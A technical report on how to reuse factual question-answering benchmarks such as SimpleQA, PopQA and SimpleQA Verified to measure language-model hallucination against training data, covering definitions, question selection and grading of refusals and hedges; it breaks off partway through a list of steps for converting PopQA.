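# Adapting SimpleQA, PopQA and similar benchmarks to measure extrinsic hallucination

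## What extrinsic hallucination is, and why a factual benchmark does not measure it directly

In research on large language models, hallucination means fluent text that lacks support in whatever the model should have relied on. Researchers disagree about whether to check a model's output against facts about the world or against its training data. This report takes the second approach and defines extrinsic hallucination as generated content that is not consistent with the training data and that the user's input neither supports nor refutes. SimpleQA and PopQA, two widely used sets of short factual questions, take the first approach and check a model's answers against an answer key of facts about the world.

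*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, which includes the question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The answer is Michio Sugeno. If a model names somebody else, its answer is wrong, but whether it is an extrinsic hallucination depends on the training data. If the data named only Sugeno, the answer contradicts the data and is an extrinsic hallucination. If the data had nothing on the 2010 award, the model made the name up, which is also an extrinsic hallucination. But if the data included a web page with the wrong winner and the model repeated it, the false answer agrees with the training data and is not a hallucination. SimpleQA gives all three answers the same grade because it compares them with the answer key, not with the training data.

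### The HalluLens definitions

The training-data view has its fullest statement in *HalluLens* (2025), a paper and benchmark by Bang, Ji and colleagues at Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. They separate three properties by what each one compares the output with:

- **Factuality** is correctness against an established outside source, whatever the training data contained.
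- **Extrinsic hallucination** is output that is not consistent with the training data, and that the input can neither support nor refute.
- **Intrinsic hallucination** is output that is not consistent with the input, such as a summary that contradicts the article it summarizes.

Their main example is a question about the latest Summer Olympics, as of December 2024, when the right answer was Paris. A model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers Tokyo, 2021. This answer is out of date and therefore factually wrong, but it is not a hallucination of either kind because it matches the training data. A model that answers Cape Town, which has never hosted the Games, hallucinates extrinsically. In the intrinsic example, the user supplies a document stating that the 2024 Games took place on Mars and asks where they took place according to the document. If the model answers Paris, it hallucinates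 intrinsically because the answer, though true, contradicts the input.

In another example, a model is asked about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist, and describes the shop's unique collections. The training data contains nothing for this description to contradict, so "not consistent" has to cover absence as well as contradiction. Other definitions use words that fit absence better. *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs* (Weng, 2024) says output should be "grounded" in the pretraining data (the bulk of the training text), and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) refers to claims without support in the knowledge a model should have encountered during pretraining. If support is the test, then a lucky guess of "Michio Sugeno" by a model that had never read about the award is a hallucination, and no answer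 key could reveal it.

In another respect, the HalluLens definition is lenient. Bang and colleagues do not count a statement as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, even when the claim is controversial. Pretraining data contains trillions of words and word fragments from the web, much of it outdated or made up, so this definition can excuse many false statements. Even reputable sources conflict. Wei and colleagues found that History.com and Wikipedia give different dates for Richard Nixon's retirement from the US Naval Reserve. A model trained on both could give either date without hallucinating, but an answer key with only one date would mark the other wrong.

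The distinction between hallucination and factuality matters mostly because the remedies differ. Bang and colleagues point out that a model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without gaining knowledge. Giving the model documents to consult improves factuality. A single score for both problems would not show which one a developer had fixed.

### Attempts, refusals and closed books

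A model's parametric knowledge is the facts stored in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A model can also get facts from the prompt or a web search. A closed-book test provides no search, documents or other tools, so the model has to answer from parametric knowledge or guess. The training data stops at a date called the training cutoff, which is why the model in the Olympics example could not have known about Paris.

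Each question has a gold answer, such as "Michio Sugeno". A grader, usually a second language model with written instructions, compares each response with the gold answer. A response is an attempt if it commits to an answer, right or wrong, and a refusal if the model declines for lack of knowledge or certainty. SimpleQA labels responses without an answer "not attempted".

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. His birthday is in autumn, so the model should have declined to answer each time. Three different dates look more like guesses than faithful recall of a bad source, though only a search of the training data could settle that.

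### Two criteria, and a proposal to reuse old benchmarks

According to Bang and colleagues, a test of extrinsic hallucination should use only questions about facts in the training data, and its score should account for refusals.

The first criterion gives refusals and errors a definite meaning. A refusal is a false refusal if the fact was in the training data, since the model had the chance to learn the answer, but it is the desired response if the fact was missing. Telling these cases apart requires some idea of what the data contained.

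The second criterion exists because plain accuracy counts refusals the same as wrong answers. In results published by Wei and colleagues, two small models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, had similarly poor accuracy, answering 5.1% and 8.6% of SimpleQA questions correctly. But Claude 3 Haiku declined 75.3% of the questions and got 19.6% wrong, while GPT-4o mini declined 0.9% and got 90.5% wrong.

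HalluLens notes that around 80% of SimpleQA's questions draw on Wikipedia, which it assumes is in the training data of most advanced models. Because SimpleQA also records refusals, HalluLens proposes keeping the questions and reinterpreting the metrics. SimpleQA reports the share of attempts that are correct. Subtracting this from 100% gives the error rate among attempts, which HalluLens calls the hallucination rate when not refused. The "not attempted" share becomes an indication of false refusal. PopQA's questions about lesser-known subjects also draw on Wikipedia, but PopQA doesn't record refusals, so HalluLens proposes adding a measure of them, possibly with a language model as judge.

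In their preprint, Bang and colleagues claim only that SimpleQA "could potentially serve as a proxy". The version they published at the ACL conference three months later adds that testers should select questions that are "arguably included in training data". This condition makes some difference, because about a fifth of SimpleQA comes from outside Wikipedia.

Agnimo and colleagues are not persuaded that SimpleQA, as it stands, tests extrinsic hallucination. They argue that this would require evidence that the model's pretraining data can answer all of SimpleQA's questions, which in general nobody has established. They prefer the questions that the HalluLens team generates directly from Wikipedia pages, where the assumption about coverage is explicit, though they still call this an approximation. Their objection is a good one against SimpleQA as a whole, but it is much weaker against a subset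 with Wikipedia sources, which would rest on nearly the same approximation as HalluLens.

Neither criterion covers a second assumption, that the training data did not contain the wrong answer. Even if the data contained the gold answer, a wrong response is an extrinsic hallucination only if no part of the data supports it. *HALoGEN* (Ravichander, Ghela and colleagues, 2025) looked for traces of models' errors in large pretraining collections and sorted the errors into three types, which match the three cases of the award question. In Type A, the correct fact was in the data and the model still got it wrong. In Type B, the data held an incorrect fact, or the model took a fact out of context. In Type C, the data held neither a correct nor an incorrect version. The mix varied by subject. When models named software packages that do not exist, the false names often appeared verbatim in the training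 text (Type B). When models assigned US senators to the wrong colleges, the correct information was often in the data (Type A). *HALoGEN* calls all of these errors hallucinations because it defines the term by world knowledge. Under the HalluLens definition, however, a model that repeats a false fact from its training data has not hallucinated.

Weng considers it impractical to search the pretraining data for conflicts with every answer, and uses world knowledge as a proxy for the data. Kalai and colleagues point out that this works if the training data contains only true statements, because then no factual error can be grounded in it. Real training data does contain false statements, but the proxy should introduce the least error where public sources agree and the answer does not change over time, which is a reason to prefer questions with one settled answer.

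### The dispute over the word

Much of the field does not use the HalluLens definition. The survey *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses "fact-conflicting hallucination" for output that conflicts with established world knowledge or that such knowledge cannot verify, and reports that recent research concentrates on this type. Kalai and colleagues treat hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and mention the definition based on training data as a common alternative. They describe extrinsic hallucinations as those that "contradict the training data or external reality", which combines the two standards.

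This usage is defensible. Someone who gets the wrong award winner from a chatbot is equally misled whether the model invented the name or copied it from a bad web page, and a tester needs only an answer key. Zhang and colleagues add that factual errors cause more trouble in practical applications than the other types of hallucination do. The drawback is that a single score combines errors from stale data, false data and invention.

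The meaning of "extrinsic" also varies. In work on summarization and translation, it described statements that the source text could not confirm, though they might well be true, and the survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) keeps that sense. Another survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), cites a definition in which "extrinsic" refers to the cause of false content, specifically a problem with knowledge rather than one internal to the model. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) agrees with HalluLens. It argues that the usual division into factuality and faithfulness (agreement with the input) confuses where an error comes from with the standard for judging it. Two papers that each report a rate of extrinsic hallucination may therefore have measured different things.

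In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose defining hallucination by the model's behavior, as a confident incorrect response. "Confident" means only that the model expresses no uncertainty, so "I don't know" is not a hallucination. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work.

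Kim and colleagues then divide hallucinations by whether some rewording of the question, or a change in instructions or settings, brings out the correct answer. All of this can be measured without access to the training data, and it fits well with SimpleQA's separate grade for refusals. However, it does not fully cover the HalluLens definition. Kim and colleagues accept that when no rewording helps, the model may have stored the fact but be unable to retrieve it, or the fact may never have been in the training data.

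*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal et al., 2025) tries to fit the competing definitions into one scheme. It argues that every test depends on three choices: a reference world that determines what is true, a view that determines how much of that world is available to the model, and a policy for conflicts between sources. A model hallucinates when it makes a claim that is false under those choices. In the paper's example, a model says that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, which went to Jon Fosse. The reference world is real-world fact, none of it is available to the model, and real-world fact overrides the model's memory. Under the same choices, the Tokyo answer to the Olympics question is a hallucination. It would not be one if the reference world were the training data up to September 2023.

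The scheme fits HalluLens less neatly in the bookstore example. Liu and colleagues classify claims as true, false or unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. If the training data never mentions Storyhouse, the description of the shop is classified as unknown, unless the tester adds a rule that anything missing from the data does not exist.

In an adapted SimpleQA, the reference world is the set of gold answers, the model sees only the question, and the gold answer takes precedence in any conflict. With these three choices, the result is an error rate against an answer key. To call it a rate of extrinsic hallucination, a tester must also assume that the training data contained the gold answers and did not contain the wrong ones. How safe that assumption is depends largely on which questions the tester keeps.

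## Choosing a question set: SimpleQA, PopQA and benchmarks that cannot be adapted

OpenAI wrote SimpleQA's rules to make answers easy to grade, but several of them also suit a hallucination test. Wei and colleagues had human annotators write each of the 4,326 questions, along with a short answer and a link to a supporting web page. A second annotator answered the question without seeing the first answer, and the question stayed in the set only if the two answers matched. The annotators' sources also had to come from at least two websites. A fact that appears on two sites is more likely to be in a model's training data than a fact that appears on one.

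Each SimpleQA question had to have a single answer that would not change. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet" could mean Chicago or the law firm Sidley & Austin, so question writers had to ask "which city" or "which company". A question about a character's partner in *Grey's Anatomy* had to name the season. Every question also had to be answerable as of December 31, 2023. If a model's training cutoff is earlier than that, the tester should drop questions about events after the cutoff.

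Wikipedia is among the sources for about 3,500 questions, followed by fandom.com (410), British university sites (154) and the film database IMDb (121). Because the dataset includes the links, a tester can keep only the questions with a Wikipedia source. However, a linked page may not contain the answer. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found that some links were invalid or irrelevant in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the set from Google.

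To estimate how many gold answers were faulty, Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. The grader marked 56 answers wrong, and a manual check traced 28 of these to faults in the questions or gold answers, an error rate of about 3%. One faulty question asked when John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce was shown at a Canadian fair, which happened in both 2014 and 2015. At this rate, a model that knew every fact would still have about 30 of 1,000 answers marked wrong. These faults hardly matter for GPT-4o, which got 60.8% of SimpleQA wrong, but they matter more as models improve.

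### Questions chosen because models got them wrong

While writing a question, the trainer saw responses from four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one response was wrong. This makes error rates on SimpleQA much higher than in ordinary use.

Suppose four models each get 10% of ordinary questions wrong. If they all miss the same questions, the rule keeps only those, and each model's error rate on the finished set is 100%. If their mistakes are unrelated, the rule keeps about 34% of the questions, and each model's error rate rises to about 29%. Real models probably fall in between, because they tend to fail on the same obscure facts.

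*Chinese SimpleQA* (He, Li and colleagues, 2024) used a similar rule. It started with 10,000 generated question-answer pairs and dropped the roughly 37% that four strong models all answered correctly. GPT-4o, one of the four, got 39.3% of the final set wrong. Putting the easy questions back would lower this to roughly 25%, if the later quality checks did not change the mix of difficulty. That figure would still not measure errors in ordinary use, because the pairs came from encyclopedic text and not from users.

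Under SimpleQA's rule, a wrong response from an OpenAI model qualified a question for the set, but a refusal did not. The set therefore favors questions on which these models guessed, and it may understate how often such models decline obscure questions in general.

Wei and colleagues tested Claude models to see whether the set was hard only for OpenAI's models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 28.9% of the questions correctly and GPT-4o answered 38.2%, so the set was not easy for Claude. But Claude declined 35.0% of the questions, and it was right more often than GPT-4o on those it answered (44.5% against 38.0%). Either the selection put GPT-4o at some disadvantage or Claude declined many questions it would have got wrong, and we cannot tell which from these results.

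Bang and colleagues warn that the benchmark HaluEval 2.0 may overstate how common hallucination is because its builders kept the questions most likely to cause it. The same objection applies to SimpleQA, though they do not raise it. An adapted SimpleQA is therefore good for comparing models, or versions of one model, but not for predicting how often users will see a hallucination.

### PopQA: questions made from a database

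Mallen, Asai and colleagues built PopQA for *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), a study of which facts models memorize. They used handwritten templates to generate questions from Wikidata, a public database that stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. For example, the triple (Zijah Sokolović, place of birth, Sarajevo) becomes "In what city was Zijah Sokolović born?" PopQA has about 14,000 questions and 16 templates, for relations such as occupation, director, father, religion and capital.

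The builders did not select questions that models failed, so PopQA avoids SimpleQA's main distortion. They did favor well-known subjects, because a purely random sample would have consisted mostly of obscure ones. A triple could enter the set only if

f > exp(8R − 6),

where f is how often the subject's names appeared in an 800 MB sample of C4, a large collection of web text, and R is a random number between 0 and 1. The right-hand side is always above zero, so a subject whose names never appeared in the sample could not enter. This is some evidence that PopQA's subjects appear in the kind of text that models train on. It is weak evidence, however, because the rule looked for the name and not for the fact, and the title of a film such as *Black* matches a very common word.

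PopQA also records each subject's popularity, measured by monthly Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered 35% of all the questions correctly, but its davinci-003 version answered only 19% of the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects. A tester should report error rates separately for popular and obscure subjects, because a single rate depends heavily on the mix of the two. For some relations, such as country, the answers are easy to guess.

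Measuring hallucination with PopQA requires replacing its original scoring. Mallen and colleagues counted a response as correct if any part of it exactly matched an accepted answer, so a response that listed five candidates could pass, while "I don't know" counted as an error. For example, GPT-3 was asked "What genre is Unknown?", a question about a fantasy magazine. It replied that "Unknown" was not a specific genre of music and could refer to something else. This response was scored as wrong, although the model had not committed to an answer.

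The magazine question also shows that a bare name can be ambiguous. "What is Michael Shelley's occupation?" refers to a singer-songwriter, but an applied mathematician has the same name. When the researchers gave GPT-3 an article about the mathematician, it gave his occupation and was marked wrong. A closed-book model could give the same answer from its training data without hallucinating. PopQA links each subject to its Wikidata entry, so a tester can find names that several entries share, then drop those questions or add a short description of the subject.

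Gaps in Wikidata cause another kind of error. PopQA accepts every object that Wikidata lists for a subject and relation, but it marks a correct answer wrong if Wikidata omits it. For the producer of the film *The Faculty*, PopQA accepted "Elizabeth Avellan and Robert Rodriguez" but rejected "Elizabeth Avellan", apparently because Wikidata listed only Rodriguez. If Avellan was also a producer, the rejected answer was incomplete but not false.

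Facts can also change after the builders collect them. Mallen and colleagues give no error rate for PopQA's gold answers, but audits of other database questions suggest what to look for:

- *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) checked Wikidata questions about obscure subjects and found that about 75% of those on company headquarters had outdated answers. Some Wikidata fields also did not mean what the question assumed. The "creator" of a Giacometti sculpture, for example, was the foundry that cast it.
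- In *DRBENCHER* (2026), which generates multistep questions from databases, annotators traced 35% of the errors to wrong or outdated data, mostly in financial filings, and 28% to descriptions that could fit more than one subject.
- *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets* (2025) found a question in the WebQSP benchmark about who is president of Peru "now". The gold answer is Ollanta Humala, who left office in 2016.

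The 75% figure does not apply to PopQA, which has no headquarters questions. Most of its relations, such as parents, birthplaces and film credits, do not change, though a person's occupation or religion can.

One remedy is to rebuild the questions from newer data. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) introduced PopVQA, a similar benchmark with images, and supplied code for doing this. For a hallucination test, though, the tester needs a snapshot from around the model's training cutoff rather than the newest data, so that the gold answers match what the model could have read. Bang and colleagues similarly suggest that developers choose a version of Wikipedia compatible with their training data.

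### SimpleQA Verified: from 4,326 questions to 1,000

Haas and colleagues removed more than three-quarters of SimpleQA, in these steps:

| Step | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 |
| Keep only one question per source page | 3,095 |
| Remove questions with very similar meanings | 2,871 |
| Remove questions with very similar wording | 2,664 |
| Remove questions whose source sites restrict AI crawling | 1,855 |
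| Balance the types of answer and the topics | 1,218 |
| Remove ambiguous questions and non-numeric answers on which sources conflict | 1,117 |
| Remove numeric answers on which sources differ by more than 5% | 1,073 |
| Remove questions that all the leading models answer correctly | 1,000 |

They also gave numeric answers an acceptable range and revised the grader's instructions.

SimpleQA was quite repetitive. It contained 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, such as "What year was the municipality of Turbo, Antioquia, Colombia, founded?" If one model declined all of these and another guessed every time, their refusal rates would differ by almost three percentage points because of one very obscure kind of fact.

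The crawling step removed 809 questions whose sources restricted AI companies' crawlers through robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers which pages they may use. Haas and colleagues removed them partly because niche facts may appear on very few sites. Removing them helps a hallucination test, because a developer that obeyed the restriction may never have collected the fact, in which case a refusal would be the right response. But the check is only indirect evidence of what the training data contains, since a crawler may have copied the page before the restriction began, another site may repeat the fact, and a site without restrictions may still be missing from the data.

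The two steps that dealt with conflicting sources removed 145 of 1,218 questions, or about 12%, far above the 3% error rate Wei and colleagues estimated. Part of the gap comes from a stricter standard, since Haas and colleagues removed questions for conflicts that a third trainer might never have noticed. Their earlier steps probably contributed too, because when choosing among similar questions they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. If a gold answer is false, a model that gives the true answer is marked wrong, so choosing questions that models got wrong also favors questions with false gold answers.

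SimpleQA Verified favors hard questions, so it is no closer to ordinary use than SimpleQA. Cleaning the data made the test easier and selecting for difficulty made it harder, so average scores barely changed. However, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored significantly lower than on the original. GPT-4o was one of the three models used to select hard questions, and the two Claude models come from the same developer as the second. The set may therefore be unfair to models that resemble those three, although the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a successor to the third, fell only slightly.

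### FACTS Parametric: a Wikipedia page for every answer

*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) describes FACTS Parametric, a closed-book set from Google that deals more directly with training data. Each of its 2,104 questions must have an answer explicitly supported by Wikipedia, which the builders chose because developers are widely assumed to train on it.

The builders began with questions that reflected the interests of many users and chose the least common topics among them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, using search, produced a provisional answer to each question, and the builders kept the question only if a Wikipedia page supported that answer. Five open-weight models then tried the questions without search, and the builders kept only the questions that all five failed. Three human annotators checked each remaining question and answer, and the builders dropped any question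 for which the annotators could not find a Wikipedia page confirming the fact.

The annotators also had to reject or correct an answer if they found both supporting and contradicting information online. Unlike a Wikipedia source alone, this check gives some support to the assumption that the training data did not contain the wrong answer. An annotator can still miss a false claim that a crawler collected, but the check leaves fewer cases in which a model repeats a claim from a bad source.

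The selection is stricter than SimpleQA's, since five models had to fail a question instead of one in four. Using open-weight models does avoid selecting against the commercial models that the leaderboard ranks. Some questions also need checking. The rules call for stable facts, but one published example asks for the boxer Cristian Mijares's record and gives 59 wins, 9 losses and 2 draws, which would change if he fought again.

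Half of the questions are private, and the data-science platform Kaggle runs the official evaluations. A tester who wants to change the instructions or the grading can use only the 1,052 public questions. These are still probably the best starting point for a general test, because each has a checked Wikipedia source. PopQA is more useful for studying how hallucination varies with a subject's popularity.

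### The benchmarks that HalluLens rules out

Bang and colleagues consider FreshQA, RealTimeQA and LongFact unsuitable as hallucination tests because they compare models' answers with current knowledge or search results, and so penalize outdated answers like Tokyo in the Olympics example. They also reject TruthfulQA, mainly because its questions target falsehoods that models learn from their training data. Some of these arguments exclude less than the authors suggest.

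FreshQA groups its 600 questions by how often the answers change. The argument applies to questions whose answers changed after a model's cutoff, but some questions have answers that never change, and a tester could use those much like SimpleQA's. Other questions contain a false premise, such as a request for the text of a 2022 tweet that Donald Trump supposedly posted after Elon Musk lifted his Twitter ban. A model that invents the text hallucinates extrinsically, much as in the bookstore example.

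Bang and colleagues write in an appendix that FreshQA can test for extrinsic hallucination, by asking about events after a model's cutoff to see whether it recognizes the limits of its knowledge. That seems right, but the tester would also need to know the correct answer at the cutoff, because the gold answers alone are not enough to tell an outdated answer from an invented one.

RealTimeQA consists of questions about current events, and according to Bang and colleagues, its regular updates ended in December 2023. All of those events are in the past for a model trained on data from 2025. The objection is therefore much weaker for newer models, as long as the tester adds a date to any question that depends on one.

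LongFact asks for long answers to prompts such as "What can you tell me about the Ghost Orchid?" Its evaluation method splits each answer into claims and checks them with Google Search. The search results are a problem because they change and may be newer than the training data. A tester could keep the prompts and check the claims against an older copy of Wikipedia, much as HalluLens does in its long-answer test. But LongFact has no short gold answers, so the tester would have to build a different test rather than just record refusals.

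The case against TruthfulQA is much stronger. Its 817 questions mostly concern common misconceptions, so the training data probably contains many of the wrong answers. Using only a subset of the questions would not solve this.

Bang and colleagues also found problems with TruthfulQA's answers and scoring. In the common multiple-choice version, the option a model assigns the highest probability counts as its answer. They examined Llama 3.1 405B's errors and concluded that its answers to more than 200 questions, about a quarter of the test, were marked wrong but could have been factually correct. Some gold answers were also out of date. One was that recreational cannabis is illegal everywhere in Asia, which was untrue for a time after Thailand decriminalized it. These faults also weaken TruthfulQA as a test of factuality. A tester could fix them with better answers and scoring, but the questions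 would still be about myths.

### A checklist for other question sets

Before adapting another benchmark, a tester should ask:

1. Is each answer in a source that the model very probably trained on? A Wikipedia page for each question is the best practical evidence, but check that the page contains the answer.
2. Was the answer the same at the model's training cutoff? Remove questions about later events, and add dates to questions that use words such as "current" or "latest".
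3. Is a wrong answer common online? Remove myths and disputed facts, because the model may have learned the false version.
4. Does the question identify one subject and one kind of answer? Add a description to any name that several people, places or works share.
5. Does the answer key include every correct answer and its alternative names?
6. Did the builders keep questions because models failed them? If so, use the error rates only for comparisons, and take care with the models used for selection and their close relatives.
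7. Do many questions ask for nearly the same thing? Keep one from each group.
8. How many gold answers are wrong? If the builders give no estimate, check a random sample by hand. If the share of faulty answers is close to the model's error rate, the set cannot measure that model well.
9. Are the questions and the model's full responses available? Published accuracy scores alone do not show which failures were refusals.

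## Asking the questions and grading answers, hedges and refusals

A model's error and refusal rates depend on how the tester words the prompt and grades the responses, as well as on the questions. The tester should therefore settle a procedure in advance and use it for every model:

1. Switch off web search, documents and other tools. Haas and colleagues found that models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so a test with search switched on would say little about parametric knowledge.
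2. Fix the model version and the sampling settings, and write them down. The main setting is temperature, which controls how much chance affects each word the model produces. Bang and colleagues set it to zero, so that the model picks the most probable continuation, and averaged three runs. Haas and colleagues kept each provider's standard settings, which are closer to what users get.
3. Choose one prompt, and decide whether it mentions declining.
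4. Ask each question in a new conversation and save the whole response. If the model writes out its reasoning first, keep that apart from the final answer, because doubts in the reasoning can mislead a grader.
5. Grade every response with the same grader and the same instructions.
6. Check a sample of the grades by hand.

Results vary slightly between runs even with fixed settings. Across the three HalluLens runs, the standard deviation averaged 0.64 percentage points for the refusal rate and 1.01 points for the error rate among attempts. A one-point gap between two models is therefore weak evidence that they differ.

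### Neutral prompts, permission to decline and stated penalties

A neutral prompt contains the question and does not mention declining to answer. PopQA's original format was "Q:", the question and "A:". Such a prompt measures what a model does by default, which is probably the best guide to how it responds to ordinary users, who rarely add instructions about uncertainty. But a wrong answer is hard to interpret, because the model may have had no sign that it lacked the fact, or it may have treated the prompt as a quiz with no penalty for guessing.

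The PopQA experiments also encouraged guessing. For the GPT-Neo and OPT models, *When Not to Trust Language Models* put 15 example questions, each with an answer, before every test question. These examples show a model the expected format, but they also suggest that every question gets an answer. Current chat models don't need them, so a hallucination test should leave them out.

The second kind of prompt permits "I don't know". An early example is in *Head-to-Tail* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023), a set of 18,171 questions about well-known and obscure subjects. The prompt asked for a short answer, or "unsure" if the model was not confident, and included two solved examples, one of them an unanswerable question with the response "unsure". *Head-to-Tail* reports the rates of correct, wrong and missing answers, counting "unsure" and empty responses as missing.

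With this prompt, GPT-4 gave no answer to about 49% of the questions, while LLaMA 33B, an older model from Meta, gave no answer to about 2% and got 80% wrong. A permissive prompt therefore measures whether a model uses an explicit option to decline, though a low refusal rate could also mean that the model follows instructions badly. The scoring also counted every response that was neither correct nor missing as wrong, so a model that declined in its own words could be marked as hallucinating.

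*AA-Omniscience* is a closed-book test of 6,000 questions on subjects such as law and medicine. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) prompted models to be clear if they did not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". The prompt makes clear that an error is worse than a refusal, but not how much worse.

The third kind of prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer. Wei and colleagues describe a scoring rule that gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for no answer and −*p* for a wrong one. If *p* is 9, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% likely to be right. Like Jackson and colleagues, they discuss such penalties as ways of scoring finished responses, so the size of the penalty does not appear in the prompt. Kalai and colleagues proposed putting the rule in the prompt. A tester could write, for example, that a correct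 answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses 9.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers tests whether a model can adjust its answers to a given level of risk. If the tester raises the penalty and the model keeps answering the same questions, either it cannot estimate its own reliability or it is not following the instruction. The test is useful, but it is further from ordinary use than asking without a stated penalty.

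I would use the neutral prompt for the main result and the permissive prompt for a second run, because how much refusals rise is also informative. The two runs need separate rows in any table, since comparing one model's neutral run with another's permissive run would mix the effect of the prompt with the difference between the models.

### SimpleQA's three grades

SimpleQA's grader sees the question, the gold answer and the response, and chooses one of three grades:

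- A response is correct if it contains the whole gold answer and nothing that contradicts it.
- It is incorrect if it contradicts the gold answer in any way, even with a hedge.
- It is not attempted if it does not fully give the gold answer and does not contradict it either.

Responses that mix an answer with doubt cause most of the difficulty in grading. The grader's instructions cover these with examples, mainly about the names of Barack Obama's children, Malia and Sasha. The table summarizes the examples and their grades under the original instructions and the revised ones that Haas and colleagues wrote for SimpleQA Verified.

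| Response | SimpleQA | SimpleQA Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Most people would say Malia and Sasha, but the model isn't sure | Correct | Correct |
| One child may be named James, but the user should check | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| "Malia." | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| One of the two is Malia, but the model isn't sure about the other | Not attempted | Not attempted |
| The model can't answer without the web, but there are two children | Not attempted | Not attempted |
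| The model doesn't know the names, but there are three children | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Malia and Sasha, or Malia and Jackie, or Joey and Malia | Incorrect | Not attempted |

A hedge therefore doesn't change the grade of a single wrong answer. This fits the HalluLens definition, because a model that suggests "James" has still produced a name that its training data presumably does not support. Kim and colleagues, however, prefer to call a wrong answer a hallucination only if it is given without any sign of uncertainty. A tester can apply both definitions by marking which wrong answers were hedged.

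The instructions treat partial answers less consistently. "Malia" alone is incomplete but contradicts nothing, so by the written definition it should be "not attempted". The instructions class it as incorrect, presumably because it implies that there is only one child. If the gold answer is 120,000, the partial answer "more than 50,000" does count as not attempted, since it neither confirms nor contradicts the figure.

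As a result, "not attempted" covers both refusals and partial answers such as "more than 50,000", which a model can give without stating that it lacks the answer. Other tests grade partial answers differently. Jackson and colleagues use a fourth grade for answers that are accurate but at the wrong level of detail, such as 25 when the answer is 24.8, while Sun and colleagues count partially incorrect answers as hallucinations. For an adapted benchmark, the simplest solution is to split "not attempted" into real refusals and responses that neither decline nor commit to an answer.

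### What SimpleQA Verified changed

To find weak points in the original instructions, Haas and colleagues collected responses from several models and had the grader score each response ten times at a high temperature. They then read the responses whose grades varied most. Any tester could copy this method with little effort. The problems they found led to changes in three areas.

SimpleQA's original grading instructions required a number to be correct to the last significant figure of the gold answer. For example, the gold answer for how many UN Volunteers served in 2019 is 8,282, so an answer of 8,333 was marked wrong. The revised gold answer includes an acceptable range, from 8,199 to 8,365. The margin is about 1% for numbers up to 10,000 and about 5% for larger ones, though counts up to 50 generally still need an exact match. After this change, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 score, which combines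 its accuracy on all questions with its accuracy on those it attempted, rose from 56.5 to 58.4 on the same 1,073 questions.

The ranges are fairer to models that learned a slightly different figure from another source, but they can also let invented figures pass. One question asks for the exact number of visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018, and the grader accepts anything from 2,006,000 to 2,217,157. A model that has learned only that the castle gets about 2.1 million visitors could make up the remaining digits and still be marked correct. A hallucination test should therefore record whether each numeric answer was exact or only in range.

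The second change concerned responses with several candidate answers. Under the revised instructions, a response may mention several possibilities, and the grader judges the one it finally commits to. If it never commits, it is graded as not attempted. Haas and colleagues wanted to stop models from gaining by listing guesses. Jackson and colleagues have a similar rule. In one of their examples, a response claims not to know who devised a philosophical thought experiment but offers two names, one of them right, and is graded as not attempted.

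I think this rule is too lenient for measuring hallucination. A model that offers "Malia and Jackie" or "Joey and Malia" has made up names, and the original grade of "incorrect" reflected this. Under the revised rule, a model could lower its error rate among attempts by turning its doubtful answers into lists. But marking every list wrong is harsh, because the model has made its uncertainty clear. Labeling lists separately lets readers see how much the choice of rule affects the results.

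The third change added responses such as "I cannot find any information" to the examples of declining to answer. The original examples included "I don't know", a request for more context and a remark that the model would need the web. A model that was asked for the full name of the Colombian footballer Juan Guzmán replied that it could not find him in the databases it had access to. The model had no tools, so the remark about databases is false, but the response as a whole declines to answer.

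A claim that the information does not exist is different, because it can be false. Another question asks how many years Burt worked in his department in the television series *Severance*, and the gold answer is seven. One model replied that the show doesn't explicitly state the number. Haas and colleagues list this among the soft refusals that confused the grader, but if the gold answer is right, the response makes a false statement about the show. Bang and colleagues tell their grader that a response that tries to correct the question is not a refusal, which seems the better rule here. Under that rule, the grader would check the *Severance* response for correctness and mark it wrong.

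### Converting PopQA

PopQA's original rule marks a response correct if it contains an accepted answer anywhere, so a refusal gets the same grade as a wrong name. Changing the list of accepted answers cannot fix this, because the rule doesn't check whether the model tried to answer. It also ignores what the rest of the response says about the matching words, so a list of guesses can pass.

Bang and colleagues grade their own Wikipedia questions in two stages, with one check for refusal and another for correctness. The same approach works for PopQA:

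1. Take each question with its full list of accepted answers, after removing or clarifying ambiguous names.
2. Send the question to the model without solved examples, and save the response.
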